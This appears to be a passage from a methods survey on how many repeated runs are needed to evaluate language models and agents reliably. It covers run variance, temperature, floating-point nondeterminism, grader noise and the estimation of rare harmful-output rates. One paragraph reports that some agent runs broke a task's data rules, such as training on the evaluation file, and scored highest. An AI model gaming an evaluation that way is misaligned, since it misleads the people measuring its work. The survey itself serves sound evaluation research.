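The same experiment has better evidence in its consistency measures. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, pass@5 is 52.9% and pass^5 is 15.5%. The difference, 37.4%, is the expected share of tasks with mixed outcomes in five runs. With $x_i = p_i(1-p_i)$, a task has mixed outcomes with probability

$$1-p_i^5-(1-p_i)^5 = 5x_i - 5x_i^2.$$

The average of $x_i$ is $w$. The average of $x_i^2$ is at least $w^2$, and at most $w/4$ because no $x_i$ exceeds 0.25. These limits mean that $w$ is between 0.081 and 0.100. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, at 76.2% and 49.1%, the same limits give a $w$ between 0.058 and 0.072.

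Estimating the score to within 1 point at 95% confidence takes 7 or 8 runs for DeepSWE-preview and 5 or 6 for Devstral-2. These ranges don't overlap, so the two agents do differ, but by much less than the extremes of the totals suggested. Because the agents use different models and different scaffolds, the difference can't be attributed to either one alone.

These run variances are not unusual for language models. Most of the values for GAIA and FRAMES lie between 0.05 and 0.10. In the LeetCode test by Zhou and colleagues, where a model writes one short program, $w$ ranged from 0.011 to 0.087, and on MuSR's multi-step reasoning questions it ranged from 0.10 to 0.20. Although agents' runs diverge almost immediately, their outcomes on a given task vary no more than answers to some ordinary questions. Small task sets, such as the 26 questions of GAIA's Level 3, increase the number of runs needed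 more than this variation does.

A benchmark of office work shows even more clearly how run totals can mislead. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on 19 templates for jobs such as searching files and querying databases. Each template had 30 versions with different values, for a total of 570 items, and most configurations had eight runs. The standard deviations of the run totals ranged from 0.66 to 2.13 points, but this range is consistent with chance. Bartlett's test gives a statistic of 34, the value expected if all 35 configurations had the same true standard deviation.

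They are not equal. Roig also published the number of successes per template in each run for three configurations, and these allow an estimate of $w$ from the items themselves:

| Configuration | Score | SD of eight totals | $w$ from the items | SD implied by $w$ | Runs for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 58.7% | 0.68 | 0.017 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking | 69.1% | 1.54 | 0.098 | 1.31 | 7 |
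| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.6% | 0.93 | 0.096 | 1.30 | 7 |

Letting Qwen3-14B reason before it acts raised its score by 10 points and its run-to-run variance nearly sixfold. Without reasoning, it got the same result on every attempt at most templates. Reasoning let it sometimes solve file-search and spreadsheet jobs that it had always failed, but lowered its pass rate on one file-handling job from 96% to 60%.

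An evaluator going by the totals would plan 4 runs for Llama 4 Maverick and 10 for Qwen3-14B with thinking, although the estimate from the items suggests that both need 7. That estimate assumes that all versions of a template are equally hard. If the versions differed in difficulty and stayed the same between runs, the true run variances would be somewhat lower than estimated.

### More variation than a binomial model predicts

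If an agent attempts a task $R$ times independently with a fixed pass probability, its number of successes follows a binomial distribution. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that results of repeated evaluations often vary more than this distribution predicts, especially for agents. They started from a Rasch model, in which the pass probability depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. They then let the probability vary around the model's prediction according to a Beta distribution. This markedly improved the fit on both AIME 2025 and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The ranking of agents hardly changed (rank correlation of at least 0.995), but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

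*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can rediscover known security flaws in software, found the same thing. Allowing for the scatter improved a measure of predictive accuracy by 155 (standard error 21).

It is tempting to conclude that agents need more runs than the binomial formulas imply. That depends on where the scatter comes from. An agent may simply be better or worse at a particular task than its general ability suggests, and its pass probability on that task then stays the same in every run. Suppose the Rasch model predicts a probability $m$, and the actual values follow a Beta distribution whose two parameters add up to $\kappa$. The average run variance is then

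$$m(1-m)\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+1},$$

which is lower than the $m(1-m)$ that the Rasch model alone would give. With $m=0.5$ and $\kappa=4$, it is 0.20 instead of 0.25, and the remaining 0.05 is variance between tasks. The fixed-benchmark score would need fewer runs. The agent's general ability would be harder to estimate, and only more tasks would help with that.

The other possibility is that pass probabilities change over time, for instance because a website or a model server behaves differently from day to day. Runs made on the same day would then agree too closely, and a stable score would require runs on several days. Finding that the Beta distribution fits better doesn't show which explanation is correct.

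Run totals can reveal shifts that affect many tasks at once. If task results were independent, the totals for the two SWE-bench agents above would have standard deviations of 1.3 to 1.4 points for the first and 1.1 to 1.2 for the second. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5 and 1.1. These results show no sign of a large shared shift, although a small one could easily go unnoticed in ten runs.

### Many configurations of one task

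Agents also have settings that a plain question-answering test lacks. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave coding agents four scientific tasks, each with a published specialist model that the agent could find and operate. They ran 432 configurations five times each on every task. The configurations differed in the instructions, how reasoning was handled, the request to check the answer, the time limit and the model. In 42% of the configurations, the agent finished in some runs and ran out of time in others.

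They then calculated how many runs per configuration bring the reliability to 0.8. Reliability here is the share of the variance between the configurations' averages that reflects real differences and not run noise:

| Task | Finished in only some runs | Typical SD between runs | Runs for 0.8 | Runs for 0.8, genuine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy redshifts | 40% | 85% | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Astronomy questions | 18% | 18% | 9.6 | 54.0 |
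| DNA promoters | 36% | 11% | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| RNA folding | 72% | 13% | 4.8 | 7.4 |

The standard deviations are percentages of the gap between a trivial answer's score and the specialist model's. The last column leaves out runs that scored little or no better than a trivial answer.

For genuine attempts, a single ICC calculated from the pooled results of the three tasks where the specialist beats the agent's own model gives 4.7 runs. The paper bases its advice to do about five runs on this number, which is the number of runs needed to tell configurations apart. The formula is $4(1-\mathrm{ICC})/\mathrm{ICC}$, with configurations in the place of questions, so the result depends on how much the configurations differ as well as on the noise. The astronomy questions need 54 runs because nearly all the agents used the same weak specialist model and the configurations hardly differed, so the high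 number doesn't mean that the agents were erratic.

The order of the tasks by number of runs needed changes when the goal is a precise score for a single configuration. The redshift task has about eight times the standard deviation of the promoter task, so it would need roughly 60 times as many runs for the same precision on this scale. For a reliability of 0.8, it would need less than twice as many.

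Instructions had a large effect on stability. In the redshift task, every finished run that was given a full recipe matched the specialist model's score, so one finished run would have been enough. When agents were given less information, between 66% and 92% of the finished runs scored at most slightly better than a trivial answer. The number of runs needed may therefore differ greatly between sets of instructions, even with the same model and task.

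This study gives unfinished runs no score, whereas the GAIA study counted them as wrong. On the RNA task, only 62% of runs finished, so five planned runs yield about three scores. Wiedmann and colleagues recommend reporting the completion rate separately.

### Many runs of one task

When a benchmark has only one task, there are no questions to average over, so only repeated runs reduce the noise. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They scored each result by its AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They tested three agents with two models each and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

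Repeated runs of the same agent and model typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. When two agents on the same model had three runs each, the weaker agent scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible selections of runs. Telling the most different agents apart would take about 39 runs of each on one model and 113 on another. Detecting the benefit of a larger model from the same family would take 21 runs.

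The number of runs varied here because the gaps varied. The noise was nearly constant. Standard deviations ranged from 0.0096 to 0.0125 across the six pairings, about the range expected by chance if all six were equal, so this task gives no evidence that one model or agent was noisier than another.

Those figures exclude ten of the 312 runs because they broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on the evaluation file. The seven highest-scoring runs in the experiment were among them. Including all ten raises the typical standard deviation to 0.0133, which would increase the number of runs required by about 55%. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also found that keeping the best rule-abiding program out of three attempts reliably gave a better program than a single attempt, although three attempts were too few to rank the agents.

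A few tasks can also account for most of the noise in a benchmark's score. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents predict the order of results in laboratory experiments and scored them by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the average for guessing. They ran GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting five times on 29 tasks. The standard deviation between runs of the same task was 0.150 pooled over all tasks, but only 0.089 for the median task. Four tasks accounted for 71% of the variation, and without them the run variance would fall to about a third.

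With one run on each of the 100 public tasks, a pooled standard deviation of 0.150 between runs of the same task gives the average score a standard error of 0.015 from run noise alone. Tu and colleagues compared two effort settings of GPT-6 Astra with one run per task, and the lower setting scored 0.022 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.031 to 0.074. If both settings vary equally between runs, run noise makes up more than half of the variance of that difference, and repeating the runs would have narrowed the interval by up to about 40%.

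## Experiments on what makes scores vary

Whether a model's score on a question changes between runs depends on the model, the question, the match between the two, and how the evaluator runs and grades the test. Experiments that change one condition at a time can identify a cause, but much of the evidence is only correlational.

### Ability and difficulty

Models are noisiest on questions that they find neither easy nor impossible. Here is an illustrative benchmark of 20 easy, 60 medium and 20 hard questions, with the pass probabilities of three invented models of rising ability:

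| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Score | $w$ | Runs for ±2 points at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 | 11% | 0.077 | 8 |
| Middling | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50% | 0.169 | 17 |
| Strong | 1 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 83% | 0.071 | 7 |

The middling model needs about twice as many runs as either of the others, and the medium questions cause almost 90% of its run variance. On a benchmark of 100 questions like the hard ones, the strong model would need 21 runs, the middling model 5, and the weak model, which always fails them, only 1. On 100 questions like the easy ones, the strong model would need 1 run and the weak model 24. A stronger model can therefore need fewer runs than a weaker one on an easy benchmark but more on a hard one.

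The GAIA results fit this pattern. GPT-5 had a lower run variance than GPT-4o on Level 1 and a higher one on Level 3. This is only a correlation, since the two models differ in many ways besides ability.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, compared models of different sizes within the Qwen3 family. They measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between answers and not from repeating the same mistake. With right-or-wrong marks, the error on question $i$ splits into

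$$1-p_i=(1-p_i)^2+p_i(1-p_i),$$

where the first term is the consistent part and the second is the variance. Over a whole benchmark, incoherence is therefore $w/(1-\mu)$, the run variance divided by the error rate.

A model with higher incoherence doesn't necessarily need more runs. In the illustrative benchmark, incoherence rises with ability, from 0.09 to 0.34 to 0.41, yet the strong model needs the fewest runs. The multiple-choice version of the measure also counts switches between two wrong options, which don't affect the score.

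Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, which they used as a measure of difficulty because models are less accurate on questions that take longer. As the Qwen3 models got larger, incoherence fell on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions is noisy. Larger Gemma 3 models were also more incoherent on the hardest questions, but larger Llama 3 models were not.

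Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group. On the easy questions, incoherence also fell, so the run variance almost certainly fell too. On the hardest questions, incoherence tended to rise while the error rate fell, so the run variance could have risen or fallen.

### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues also found that incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning on GPQA and with the number of actions an agent takes on SWE-bench Verified. Harder problems usually take longer, so difficulty alone could explain both results.

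To separate the effect of answer length from that of question difficulty, the researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question and divided them at that question's median length. The longer answers were clearly more incoherent but about equally accurate. At equal accuracy, higher incoherence means higher run variance. Difficulty can't explain the difference, because both groups contain the same questions. Length may still not be the cause, because a model that happens to start with an unpromising approach may both write more and reach a less predictable answer.

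A reasoning budget controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Raising it on GPQA improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If anything, allowing more reasoning reduced the variance between runs, which suggests that length is not the cause.

Turning reasoning on can have the opposite effect, as it did for Qwen3-14B in Roig's test of office tasks. The two results are compatible if reasoning lets a model sometimes solve tasks it had always failed. The cause would then be how hard the tasks are for the model, which reasoning changes.

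For each multiple-choice question in GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues used ten sets of worked examples and collected three answers with each set, so the variance in their results includes the effect of changing the examples. They also directly tested the benefit of averaging, using 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini. Averaging $E$ answers divided the variance by $E$ and left the consistent part of the error unchanged, as the formula $w/R$ predicts.

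### Temperature zero

Lowering the temperature has made scores steadier in some experiments but not in others, even though it should make a model's runs more similar. Wang found less noise between runs on CRUXEval at a temperature of 0.2 than at 0.8, but Bjarnason and colleagues found no reduction in noise on SWE-bench Verified at a temperature of zero.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. The best and worst runs differed by up to 15 points. These are the results for two of the tasks, a navigation puzzle with 250 questions and college mathematics with 100, when the prompt included worked examples:

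| Model | Navigation: same answer in all runs | Mathematics: same answer in all runs | Mathematics: right in only some runs | $w$ on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96% | 89% | 5% | 0.005–0.013 |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 50% | 44% | 0.05–0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 22% | 46% | 0.06–0.12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 25% | 63% | 0.09–0.16 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 85% | 7% | 72% | 0.11–0.18 |

The last column gives the range of run variances consistent with the share of questions that had mixed outcomes, calculated as for the SWE-bench agents. To measure the mathematics score to within 1 point at 95% confidence, GPT-3.5 needs 2 to 5 runs and Mixtral needs 41 to 70. Their median scores were similar, at 38% and 31.5%, so ability doesn't explain the difference.

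Answer length may explain the difference in consistency. GPT-3.5 produced exactly the same text in all ten runs for 76% of the mathematics questions, while the other models did so for none of them. Across the tasks, Atil and colleagues found that models with longer outputs were less consistent between runs. This is a correlation, as is their finding that more accurate models were more consistent when the prompt included examples.

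The paper also mentions gaps of up to 70 points between the best and worst possible performance. These gaps compare two hypothetical runs, one combining the model's best score on each question and the other its worst, and no two actual runs differed that much.

### Servers, rounding and hardware

When Atil and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, it gave the same answers every time. This suggests the variation came from how companies serve the models.

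*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) identifies a reason the calculation can differ when an evaluator sends the same request twice. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The calculation for one request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

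He tested this by asking Qwen3-235B to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With modified software in which the batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 outputs were identical throughout. This establishes the cause of the variation in the texts, but not in benchmark scores. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the modified software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

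Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on scores. They ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of graphics card type, number of cards and batch size. They then repeated the tests with more precise arithmetic, using 32 bits per number instead of 16. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across the twelve combinations, in percentage points, with BF16 as the 16-bit format:

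| Model | AIME 2024, 16-bit | AIME 2024, 32-bit | MATH500, 16-bit | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

More precise arithmetic removed nearly all the variation, which shows that rounding caused it. Scores varied more for the two DeepSeek models, which reason at length, than for the other two, and every model's scores varied more on AIME, which has only 30 questions, than on MATH500.

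For the first model, scores were no steadier at temperature zero than with ordinary sampling. Zhu and colleagues tested the same model on AIME 2024 at a temperature of 0.6, and their run count implies a standard deviation of about 6.5 points per run. The standard deviation of 9.2 points at temperature zero comes from only twelve results, so the true value could be anywhere from about 6.5 to 15.5. The 9.2 estimate may be somewhat high by chance, because it is about the most that independent answers to 30 questions allow.

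A rounding difference matters only when two candidate words are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Such near-ties were common in the reasoning models. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which examined the probabilities of candidate words, found similar amounts of numerical noise in different models. The noise significantly changed probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but had a negligible effect on those near 0 or 1. Models therefore differ mainly in how often their top candidates are nearly tied and how many words they write.

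Answer length may also explain much of the disagreement about temperature zero. If rounding changed one token in 2,000, two 20-token answers would differ only about 1% of the time, but two 10,000-token answers would differ about 99% of the time. After the first difference, the model is effectively making a new attempt at the question. Temperature zero would therefore make short answers steadier but do little for long reasoning or agent runs. This fits Wang's observation that lowering the temperature had a different effect on noise when models reasoned step by step.

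More precise arithmetic makes a score repeatable, but that score can still be far from the model's average over ordinary sampling. An evaluator who always uses one machine and one batch size may see no variation, while another laboratory gets a score several points different. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend repeated runs with sampling where the budget allows, and 32-bit arithmetic for a single run at temperature zero. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) go further in *Stochastic CHAOS*, arguing that evaluators should want a stable distribution of answers because a single fixed answer hides the model's uncertainty.

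Changing the temperature can also change the average score. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) reports that temperatures between 0 and 1 had little effect on MMLU scores, but that mathematics and coding scores were much worse at 1.5. DeepSWE-preview did much worse on SWE-bench Verified at temperature 0. An evaluator who lowers the temperature to reduce the number of runs needed may therefore change the average score they are trying to measure.

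*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users can't set GPT-5's temperature. The number of valid test cases GPT-5 produced changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements, but these changes largely cancelled out, and its overall success rate was close to 96% in all three runs.

### Prompt wording and repeated answers

The relative importance of the prompt and of chance depends on what the evaluator measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, by Haase and colleagues, provides experimental evidence from 12 models, ten prompts and 100 answers to each prompt. These are the shares of the variance in how original the ideas were and in how many ideas the models gave:

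| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Match between model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated answers to the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate a model's average score over all prompts of this kind but uses only one prompt. Collecting ten answers instead of one would remove 62% of the error variance for the number of ideas, but only 16% for originality. Most of the error in originality comes from the choice of prompt, so repeating the same prompt does little to reduce it.

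These prompts differed more than those in most prompt-resampling studies. Some told the model to avoid generic ideas or to act as the most creative person on the planet. Four made only small changes, such as rewording the request or adding spelling mistakes, and scored about the same on originality as the original prompt. The 36% therefore mostly reflects different instructions, and would probably be much lower for prompts with the same meaning.

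Model rankings also depended on the prompt. Grok 4.1 ranked first for originality with the creative-person prompt but fell as low as eleventh with others, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second with every prompt. All the results come from one task about plastic bottles, and the variation between repeated answers may reflect changes on the providers' servers as well as random sampling.

Prompt wording can matter far less on multiple-choice questions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing tested three models on MMLU with four prompts, and average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the prompts. All prompt effects together accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score, while differences between questions accounted for about 80%.

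### Graders

A score can vary even when the model's answers stay the same. Messing took 141 answers from four models on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and had three other language models grade them repeatedly with five versions of the grading prompt. Because the answers were fixed, all the variation between grades of the same answer came from the grading.

General differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements about particular answers added 16.7%, and differences in how the judges responded to the grading prompts added 12.4%. Changing the prompt for all judges and repeating the grading contributed less than 0.5% each. Dropping any one judge left the combined share of the three judge-related sources between 68% and 83%, so no single judge was responsible for their large share.

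Repeated grading has a small share partly because averaging over many answers and repeats had already reduced it. For a single answer, the variance between repeated grades ranged from 0.001 for specialised advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. This part of the grader's noise adds to the run variance, so one set of questions can need more runs than another even with the same grader. A variance of 0.033 is a third to two thirds of the run variance of most agents on GAIA and FRAMES.

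A judge that is always strict lowers the score by a similar amount in every run, so the runs may agree closely even though the score depends heavily on the choice of judge. Comparing the judge's grades with human grades can reveal the problem.

### Faults in the test set-up

In the MMLU test, Messing also tried a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many answers were too long and ended before the model gave its choice. Counting them as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth prompt because it didn't ask for the same kind of answer as the others.

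Epoch AI found similar faults when it ran the same open models through different companies' servers. Some servers rejected requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or incomplete answers, and some had a lower limit on answer length than advertised. These faults affected newer models more than established ones. Epoch AI counted an answer as wrong if three retries failed, so part of the difference between models' scores came from how well the companies served them.

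Occasional failures increase the run variance even for a consistent model. If a fraction $f$ of its answers goes missing at random, a question it would otherwise always pass has a pass probability of $1-f$ and a variance of $f(1-f)$. A model that always passes 80% of 200 questions and always fails the rest would normally get its exact score in one run. If 5% of its answers go missing, its run variance rises from 0 to 0.038, and it needs 8 runs for a 95% confidence interval of ±1 point. Those runs would average about 76%, 4 points below the model's real score.

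Other parts of the set-up can change the score without necessarily making it vary more between runs. According to Epoch AI, switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Average scores for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% across several prompts and temperatures, but with only 198 questions, Epoch AI could not distinguish those differences from chance.

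Scaffolds can also affect some models more than others. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models with six scaffolds at the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that work through a command line. A scaffold's effect varied between models with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's intervals, which account only for variation between repeated runs, did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing's intervals included variation from the choice of tasks and scaffold, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

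## Safety tests and rare failures

A model that responds harmfully to 1% of requests scores only 0.9 points lower than one that does so for 0.1%, but it fails ten times as often. A tolerance of ±1 point is too coarse to tell them apart. For rare failures, evaluators need a relative tolerance, such as ±50% of the true rate.

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ and an evaluator collects $n$ independent answers. The standard error of the observed failure rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If $p$ falls a hundredfold, the standard error falls only about tenfold, so it grows as a share of the rate. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative standard error, $\sqrt{(1-p)/(np)}$. Setting $z$ of these equal to the relative tolerance $r$ and solving for $n$ gives

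$$n = \frac{z^2(1-p)}{p\,r^2}.$$

With a failure rate of 1% and a relative tolerance of 50%, the estimate should land between 0.5% and 1.5%. At 95% confidence, this takes $3.84 \times 0.99/(0.01 \times 0.25)$, or about 1,520 independent answers. The two kinds of tolerance lead to opposite conclusions about which models need the most testing:

| Failure rate | Answers for ±1 point | Answers for ±50% of the rate |
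|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,600 | 15 |
| 10% | 3,460 | 138 |
| 1% | 380 | 1,520 |
| 0.1% | 38 | 15,400 |
| 0.01% | 4 | 154,000 |

The expected number of failures among those answers is $np$, which is close to $z^2/r^2$ for any low rate. An evaluator therefore needs about 15 failures for ±50%, or 384 for ±10%. *SCARCE* (2026), which proposes a faster method for rare failures, gives a figure of about 10 million answers for 10% relative error at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The 10% there is one standard error, and a 95% confidence interval of ±10% would take 38 million answers.

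On a benchmark of $N$ prompts, the run variance $w$ replaces $p(1-p)$, and the required number of runs is $z^2w/(Np^2r^2)$, where $p$ is the average failure rate. With 100 prompts and an average failure rate of 1%, a tolerance of ±50% requires 16 runs if every prompt fails 1% of the time. If one prompt always fails and the others never do, a single run gives the exact rate for this benchmark, but that rate is weak evidence about prompts outside the benchmark because it depends on one prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) reports that risk is often concentrated in the few queries most likely to trigger a failure.

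### What zero failures show

If a model has failure rate $p$, the probability that it gives $n$ independent answers without failing is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit of $1-0.05^{1/n}$ at 95% confidence. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small trials of new treatments. The limit is close to $3/n$, a rule that Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons who had seen no complications.

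If a model fails in none of 300 answers, its true failure rate could still be 1%. If it fails in none of 20, the rate could be 14%. The usual interval would have zero width in both cases, as it does for a perfect score. A bootstrap interval would too, because it comes from resampling the observed answers, and none of them are failures. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals perform poorly on small evaluations in general.

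The limit applies to the average over the prompts tested. If 100 prompts get three answers each and none fails, the average failure rate is probably below 1%, but any particular prompt could still fail up to 63% of the time. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, ran each combination of task and agent software four times. On average, 46.0% of the combinations were compromised in a single run, and 55.0% were compromised at least once in four runs. According to the paper, zero compromises in four runs do not establish safety.

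A count of zero failures also means only that the grader found none. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm as well as how many patients they studied. If a grader misses half of all harmful answers, 300 answers without a detected failure are compatible with a true failure rate of 2%.

### Refusals that change between runs

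*The Instability of Safety*, first published in December 2025, measured how often models change their response to the same harmful request. Four models answered each of 876 requests 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of the 20 answers 92.5% of the time. The majority label of three answers matched it 95.1% of the time, and that of ten answers 97.8%, although part of this rise comes from the smaller samples' overlap with the 20 answers. A single answer matched the majority label of five answers at the same temperature 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

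The study reports these agreement figures only for Llama, but its stability index gives the single-answer figure for every model. The index is the share of a prompt's answers that have the most common label, so its average is the chance that one randomly chosen answer matches the majority. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the grader, the results were:

| Model | One answer matches majority of 20 | Label changes within 20 answers | Label changes within 5, temperature 0 | Label changes within 5, temperature 1 |
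|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.5% | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4% | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.8% | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 93.8% | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Gemma was clearly the steadiest model overall, and the other three were too close to rank. Llama was nearly as steady as Gemma at temperature 0 but changed its label on the most prompts at temperature 1, so a comparison of stability at one temperature may not hold at another. A high refusal rate didn't guarantee consistency, since Gemma was the steadiest but refused least often (78.5% of answers), while Qwen 3 refused most often (92.5%).

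Llama's agreement is 94.4% here and 92.5% above because the graders differ. Some label changes came from the grader alone. Qwen 2.5 produced exactly the same text five times for 154 prompts, but Claude gave mixed labels to the responses for 9 of them. The three-way labels also count a switch between refusal and partial help as a change. Treating partial help as refusal lowers the average share of prompts with changing labels from 24.9% to 11.4%.

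Agreement with the majority is a poor measure of rare failures. If a model complies with a request in 2 of 20 answers, the majority label is still "refusal". Taking more answers makes the evaluator more certain of that label, even though the model still complies 10% of the time. The share of prompts whose label changes between answers never falls as answers are added, and neither does the count of distinct answers to paraphrases, so a share based on 20 answers isn't comparable with one based on five.

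### What "levelled off" means

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reports that estimated failure rates stabilised at about 20 to 50 answers per prompt. The main experiment tested four models on 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, with 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0. The paper doesn't define how small a change counts as "stabilised", and the error keeps shrinking as answers are added. It falls by 37% between 20 and 50 answers and by another 29% between 50 and 100. A running average looks flatter over time simply because each new answer changes it less.

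The published failure rates show how precise the estimates would be in that range. These are the largest margins at 95% confidence, as a percentage of the failure rate, for the average over all 90 prompts:

| Model and definition of failure | Failure rate | Margin, 20 answers | Margin, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3N E4B, harmful answers only | 5.4% | ±19% | ±12% |
| Gemma 3N E4B, all failures | 19.5% | ±9% | ±6% |
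| gpt-oss-20b, harmful answers only | 1.3% | ±41% | ±26% |
| gpt-oss-20b, all failures | 7.8% | ±16% | ±10% |

Fifty answers per prompt are enough to estimate gpt-oss's overall failure rate to within 10%. These failures include harmful answers, garbled text, and answers that avoid the request without clearly refusing it. Estimating the rate of harmful answers alone to the same precision could take 334 answers per prompt. The number of answers needed therefore depends on what counts as a failure, as well as on the model and the prompts.

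The number of runs needed can also depend on the temperature. Broadwater used only 20 answers per prompt at temperature 0.8, expecting failures to be more common there. For gpt-oss, the failure rate instead fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8, so reaching the same relative precision would have taken nearly three times as many answers as at temperature 0.

None of these rates is very low. If a model fails on a prompt once in 1,000 answers, 50 answers will contain no failure 95% of the time. The estimated failure rate then stays at zero and looks stable. The curve in *When No Benchmark Exists* also can't show whether a rare failure rate has settled, because it measures stability in points.

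Broadwater also argues that testing with few answers hides failures. With three answers per prompt, Gemma scored 97.8% and gpt-oss 98.9%. Applying the paper's marking scheme to the labels from 100 answers gives 87.6% and 92.4%. Using fewer answers makes an average noisier but doesn't systematically raise it, and a score from three answers to each of 90 prompts should be within about 4 points of the long-run score. These gaps are larger, so something else must have differed between the two tests, possibly the grading.

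Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests and collected 10,000 answers to each request from each model at temperature 1. With a single answer at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 answers, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. Llama looked safer than Qwen on this measure until about 1,000 answers per request. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

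These shares count every request that received at least one harmful answer, so they give little information about how often a model fails. They are also very sensitive to grading errors. A grader that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests at least once, even for a model that never fails. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that graders make mistakes, and the repeated labels in *The Instability of Safety* suggest that these mistakes can be far more common than one in 10,000.

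### Very low error rates with fewer samples

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed by making failures more common during the test and then correcting for this. Suppose a type of problem makes up 1% of a test but half of the evaluator's sample. Each failure on it then counts as one fiftieth of a failure. If $P(x)$ is the normal probability of drawing case $x$, $Q(x)$ its probability in the altered test, and $f(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

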